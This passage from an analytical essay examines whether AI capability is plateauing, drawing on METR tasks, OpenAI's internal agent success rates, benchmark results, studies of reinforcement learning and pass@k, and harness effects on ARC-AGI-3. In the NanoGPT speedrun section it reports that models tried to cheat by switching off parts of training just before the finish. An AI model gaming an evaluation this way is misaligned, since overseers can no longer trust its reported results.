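Both findings can be true if METR's bar is lower than the standard for work its staff would use, just as a student's research proposal can pass without anyone wanting to fund it. The best designs would then be passable, though METR's researchers would still rather write their own. Moving from clearly below a standard to borderline above it within a year is fast progress, so models seem to be improving from a low start.

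The graders were also the intended users. A METR researcher who picks an evaluation has to spend months running it and defending the results, so will care whether it measures something that matters. Their verdict is therefore more informative than a general rating of quality, though they may have marked down a good design because it was unfamiliar.

In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither news account says who the people were or how METR decided which scores were right. If METR compared each score with other people's ratings, the result shows only that models are poor at predicting what people think of an argument, which is a different weakness from judging arguments poorly.

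METR has too few judgment tasks to measure a trend like the one in time horizons. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects it will remain hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

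### Real work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure how often their own staff's requests to AI agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on research tasks at the company. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would take.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
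| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, and success on longer tasks nearly tripled. But the October figures are low for models that can supposedly finish a week's work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's post with figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian technology press report on the post.

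| Kind of work | Success rate of agents working alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Some of the models' weakest results are in programming, which is supposed to be their strongest subject. A lack of taste or judgment therefore can't entirely explain the gap.

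In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses these data, and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer, or almost nine hours, for OpenAI.

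The 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in the models' favour, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

Requests that nobody could complete as written have a large effect at the 80% level. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80% at any task length. The accuracy of Naam's figure therefore depends heavily on how well he has estimated the share of bad requests.

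His conclusion that progress is much slower than forecast also depends on the success rate. If we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can roughly fit METR's curve to them.

| Rough fit to OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubles, with a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Naam adjusted his data and this sketch uses unadjusted data, so the match with his 16 minutes is partly luck. The 80% figures are also much less reliable than the others, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. Still, they show how Naam can find very slow growth at 80% while OpenAI reports success rates that have doubled or nearly tripled.

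METR expected some of the difference in level. Its task times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an employee who already knows the code might work up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then count as nearly three hours on METR's scale. A full tenfold adjustment would cut the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. A gap would remain, as Naam says, but it would be much smaller than his headline suggests. He notes that the *AI 2027* forecasters had also warned that benchmark times and real times could differ, though he says their original scenario overstates real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

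In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania has since cited one of Naam's charts in reply to a critic who extrapolates benchmark trends to very short timelines. That argument is about how soon AI will transform the economy. OpenAI's figures are still rising, which matters more for whether models plateau at the human level.

The agents may even be improving faster than the averages suggest, because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and staff give them equal numbers of each, so the average is 40%. The agents improve to 70% and 30%, and staff then give them four hard tasks for every easy one. The average falls to 38%, although the agents have become better at both.

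OpenAI doesn't report how often its researchers would have succeeded at the same tasks without AI. An agent's 46% success rate can't be compared with an assumed 100% for people, because some research ideas are bad and would fail no matter who carried them out.

### What OpenAI's researchers still do better

When OpenAI asked its researchers about the tasks they don't delegate, they mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian report. Researchers in post-training and safety attributed all the main ideas to people. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones.

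The staff still think they are better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher was confident that they knew better than the models which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

People's opinions of their own judgment are weak evidence, especially when the question is whether a program could replace it. How much researchers use and value the agents adds a little evidence. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Researchers who value the agents this highly probably aren't acting out of prejudice when they rate the agents' taste below their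 own.

Anthropic has published less detail of this kind, and it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Long projects with scattered information

GDPval, on which the best models now win most comparisons with professionals, gives the worker a tidy set of files. In AA-Briefcase, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, each of the 91 tasks simulates a project of several weeks, and the model instead has to work from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files.

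In June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the benchmark's tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

A score that requires a model to meet every criterion is very strict. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each with a probability of 84%, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. With a probability of 95%, it would do so 36% of the time. Criteria on real projects aren't independent, because one missed email can spoil several parts of a report, but a model that scores 3% may still get most of the work right, and a modest improvement on each criterion could raise its score a great deal. The 31 tasks on which every model failed most of the criteria are better evidence of a serious weakness.

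Models make different kinds of mistakes as they improve. Weaker models overlook relevant files or produce something unusable. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources. A client might not notice such an error until it has done damage, so a report from a stronger model could need more careful checking than one that is obviously unusable.

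The Decoder gives no human score. A consultant who had spent weeks on the project would know which spreadsheet was current, but one who had just received the whole archive might also miss something in most tasks. Without a human baseline, the test shows that the models' work is incomplete but not how far they are behind people. The results also come from a single date. Several stronger models have come out since June, and until they are tested, nobody can tell whether progress has stalled or the first scores were just low.

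The clearest human comparison for a related skill comes from PaperArena. PhD experts scored more than twice as high on it as the best research agent, but that result also comes from older models.

### Research in which most ideas fail

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried to test the whole research process. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves. The papers' authors rejected both results. They were demanding judges because they knew the problems better than almost anyone, but they might also have favoured their own approach. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and one round of tests can't show a trend.

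METR has a way to compare people and models on research without a reviewer. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants have to think of ideas to try, and the training time shows whether they worked. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut that time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR compares costs. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

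The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a model and people would achieve the same improvement. The model is the cheaper choice only below that budget. Suppose a model achieves a 1% gain for $1,000 but can't improve on it at any budget, and people need $2,500 for the same gain. The model's expenditure horizon is then $2,500, and with a larger budget people would achieve a larger gain.

METR gave several models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. The highest expenditure horizon for any model was $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

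The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. He liked one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 and described most of the rest as adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

Within a single run, the models ran out of useful ideas early. This plateau doesn't fit a ceiling set by expert work, which should be at about the experts' level and hold from one model to the next. The models stopped far below the volunteers' level, and later models got further than earlier ones. METR hasn't tested several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the contest.

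All of these agents worked alone, while most researchers use a model as an assistant. A person who leaves the small, easy improvements to the model and makes the harder choices might do better than either would alone. METR is cautious even about this, because in some of its earlier work people using AI did worse than people without it. Measuring the benefit properly would require an experiment in which the same researchers work both with and without a model.

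## What causes the plateaus: data or something else

A stall like the one on the NanoGPT speedrun could have several causes. The cause should affect where scores stall and what would get them rising again.

| Explanation | Where scores should stall | What should raise them |
|---|---|---|
| Human-expert ceiling | Near the best human level, in every subject | More expert data, but only up to that level |
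| Too few records of expert work | Below expert level, on work that people seldom write down | More of those records |
| Missing feedback | At any level, on work whose results are hard to check | A reliable check to train against |
| Perception | On tasks with images, charts or screens | The same information as exact text |
| Memory | On long tasks | Letting the model keep its earlier working |
| Harness | In one software set-up but not in another | Different software around the same model |
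| Faulty test | At the highest score the answer key allows | A corrected key |

Human data has two rows because people make two different claims about it. The first is that expert work contains nothing better than expert performance to learn from, and only this claim describes a human-expert ceiling. The second is that the model hasn't seen enough expert work.

The best way to choose between the causes in the table is to change one and hold the rest fixed. Examiners have done this for the last row by correcting faulty answer keys, which raised scores. For feedback, the closest test is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, which adds an automatic check but no new human solutions.

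### What pass@k measures

A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems. It could also mean that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

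pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves each one on 5% of its attempts. Afterward, it solves six on 80% of its attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer, but training has left it unable to solve four of the ten problems the base model could solve.

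Attempts cost money, so researchers usually draw n attempts per problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of the n attempts contains at least one correct attempt. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

### Evidence that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern in real models. They compared models with up to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

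| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts by about five percentage points. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 when it had many attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23.

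Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Six problems is a small sample, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

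In their explanation, the model learns only from its own attempts, which resemble what it already tends to write. An attempt very different from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because Go allows at most a few hundred moves per turn, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

Newer studies of models this size mostly reach the same conclusion. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they were trained from, on physics and mathematics problems. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its tries. The third part was rarely significant, even though eight tries can make existing ability look new. A model that solves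 a problem on 5% of attempts will fail all eight about two times in three. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. In a random sample of new steps that a human had confirmed, nine out of ten also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a smaller repeat, is less informative. It reports that training raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. The pass@64 scores would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, in which case the drop is one problem.

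### Cases in which training adds new ability

*AuXSpec* (2026) found the opposite on a programming task. The model had to write a specification, a precise statement of what a program should do that a computer can test. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the model solved 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% afterwards. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version didn't, and missed one that the earlier version solved. It also did better with eight attempts than the earlier version with 256.

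*AuXSpec* also cites ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. The extra training reportedly expanded the set of problems the model could solve, with the largest gains where the starting model was weak. Longer training alone can't be enough, since Yue's model could solve fewer problems after 450 steps than after 150.

*KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps. The trained model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. This is weaker evidence because the base model had only sixteen attempts, and Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

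### Why the studies disagree

Part of the answer lies in whether the model ever succeeds during training. In GRPO, the method behind most of Yue's results, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get at least one pass in a group of eight less than 1% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)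 points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no signal.

Researchers have found ways around this. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used a route-finding task much like the one on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed. After training that included easier versions of the task, the model solved a version that the base model could not. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) took programming tasks that the starting model never solved and first gave partial credit for each test passed. The model still passed all the tests less than 1% of the time. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, and a run stopped at step 400 would have looked like a plateau. Success then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

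What a model can do before reinforcement learning also matters. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained one model on the separate skills that a task combines and another directly on examples of the finished task, then applied reinforcement learning to both. Before reinforcement learning, the first model couldn't match its later performance with 512 attempts, while the second could match its own with 32. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, but only if the model already has those skills.

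Sharpening and new ability can be the same thing. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any realistic pass@k test to detect. If training raises its accuracy to 95% on these steps, which it could already do some of the time, it completes the proof 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that improving solvable sub-tasks produces chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. This effect would also explain Yang's results on physics problems, where most of the new steps already appeared in the starting model's attempts.

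What counts as "new" therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually write any proof. The paper trains the same small model with GRPO and with a second method. The model trained with the second method solved three AIME problems that neither the base model nor the GRPO-trained version could solve in a large but finite number of attempts.

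Even if Yue and colleagues are right about every model they tested, they have found a limit set by the base model, which is different from a limit at the human level. Suppose a base model could prove an open theorem once in 10,000 attempts, and training made it succeed every time. Yue and colleagues would count that as sharpening, even though no expert had proved the theorem. What a base model can do depends on its pretraining text, so their result is evidence that data matter, but it doesn't show how expert performance compares with the base model's limit.

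They also tested directly whether better data helps. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts.

### Changing only the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

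In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software around the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48%.

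OpenAI sells the service whose settings it was recommending, but ARC Prize then measured the same effect itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management. Both results were published on the same day, but they used different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness alone accounts for about 36 points.

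With the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by members of the public who completed a level, so it doesn't represent expert players. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

Changing two settings closed much of the gap between Sol's official score and the performance of ordinary people at learning unfamiliar games, with no change to the model or its training data. Someone who saw only the official score might have concluded that language models were stuck far below ordinary people. A better model also helped, since Astra passed 60% even with the standard harness. These results don't separate the effect of memory from that of the harness, because the better harness supplied the memory.

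Marcus argued in May 2026 that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and less from bigger models. He meant this as a criticism of scaling. If he is right, it is also evidence against the idea that human data limits complete systems, since developers improved them without finding better human writing.

### Longer reasoning, and perception

ARC Prize also ran the same Astra model on the same games at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model reasons.

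| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the score rises by 45 points from low to maximum effort. The score with no reasoning doesn't fit this pattern, since it is twice the score at low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. In the other column, effort makes almost no difference. One reason is that the scores there are already close to the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement. OpenAI's account of Sol suggests another, which is that a model that remembers its earlier conclusions has less to work out before each move.

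Yang's study provides a second test. The starting models closed most of the gap in finishing when they had a larger token budget, without reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning was therefore due to the starting models having too few tokens.

Perception is harder to isolate. Yue and colleagues found their usual crossover on geometry problems with diagrams, but the models saw the diagrams both before and after training, so the result doesn't show whether they misread the diagrams or reasoned badly about them. A clean test would give a model each problem twice, once with a chart and once with the numbers behind it. If the model scored 60% with the charts and 85% with the numbers, misreading the charts would account for the 25-point gap. On ARC-AGI-3, misread images can't explain the low scores because the games reach the model as text, though the model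 could still have trouble recognising a shape in rows of symbols.

### Stalls far below the experts

On PaperArena and the NanoGPT speedrun, the best models performed well below the people they were compared with. If the quality of expert work set the limit, models should level off near expert level. So if these gaps are plateaus and not just early scores, something else must be limiting the models.

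A reasonable data-based explanation is that experts leave few records of how they do such work. But a lack of records gives no reason to expect models to stop improving at the human level.

### Why feedback and data are hard to tell apart

The feedback explanation predicts that models will do worst where results are hard to check. *SARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly on tasks with objective answers and automatic checks, a limit it calls the "bottleneck of verifiability". Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

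Scientists also rarely write down how they choose a research direction. They publish the project that worked and leave out most of the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Strong mathematics and weak judgment therefore fit both explanations, because mathematics has proof checkers and a huge written record, while much judgment work has neither. Telling the explanations apart requires tasks that have one but not the other.

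| | Many records of expert work | Few records of expert work |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Contest mathematics, programming | An unfamiliar puzzle game |
| Hard to check | Literary style, philosophical argument | Choosing a research direction |

Results on puzzle games suggest that the plateaus come more from a lack of feedback than from a lack of expert data. Nobody has written expert guides to ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, yet Astra plays them efficiently. Developers can build similar games and let a model practise on them, much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. Practice can therefore make up for missing expert records when the model's results can be checked.

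The evidence on literary style favours data as the cause of the plateaus. Although no automatic check exists for good prose, fine-tuning on expert authors' work led trained writers to prefer the model's prose. Part of that gain may come from undoing the chat assistant's bland style.

A result from philosophy gives some support to the feedback explanation. Models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, even though philosophers have published arguments and objections for more than two thousand years. But published philosophy seldom shows anyone scoring an argument, so there may be little data on that particular skill.

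OpenAI's internal figures don't fit the feedback explanation well either. Its agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code that runs finished models, even though code is usually easier to test. But the coding requests may have been harder, which makes it difficult to compare the two kinds of work.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that rewards are especially rare when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. Adding a check to such a subject might achieve nothing, because no attempt would pass it. A developer who tried only that could wrongly conclude that feedback wasn't the problem.

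### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the two explanations, researchers need a judgment task with a hidden answer that they can reveal to some models and withhold from others. Small machine-learning experiments would work. Each question would describe a training set-up and ten proposed changes, and ask which change will help most. The researchers would run all ten to find the answer. Random guessing is right 10% of the time, so a model that trains on the outcomes would get some reward from the start.

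They would then make four copies of one model. The first gets no extra training. The second trains on recordings of experienced researchers reasoning aloud as they choose, without learning which changes worked. The third practises on the same questions and gets a reward when its choice turns out best. The fourth gets both kinds of training. Finally, all four answer new questions.

| If the cause is | Records only | Outcomes only | Both |
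|---|---|---|---|
| Too few records | Large gain | Small gain | About the same as records only |
| Missing feedback | Small gain | Large gain | About the same as outcomes only |
| A lack of both, each needing the other | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |

The experienced researchers would also answer the final questions, so their scores could be used to test for a ceiling. If the copy trained only on their reasoning levelled off at the best researcher's score as the number of recordings grew, while the copies trained on outcomes passed it, that would be good evidence that imitation has a ceiling and that language models in general do not. If the imitator also passed the best researcher, that would count against the ceiling argument even for imitation.

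The time and cost look manageable. With 2,000 practice questions and 400 final ones, the researchers would need 24,000 small training runs, or 2,000 hours of computing at five minutes each. Recording half an hour of expert reasoning for each practice question would take 1,000 hours and cost $150,000 at $150 an hour. If two copies each scored around 40% on the final questions, chance would typically move the difference between them by about 3.5 points, so it would be unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. Results also vary between training runs, so the researchers should train each copy several times.

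Running five-minute experiments is very different from choosing a research programme that will take years. The researchers could repeat the test with changes that take an hour or a day to evaluate, to see whether the same kind of training still helps most as feedback gets slower.
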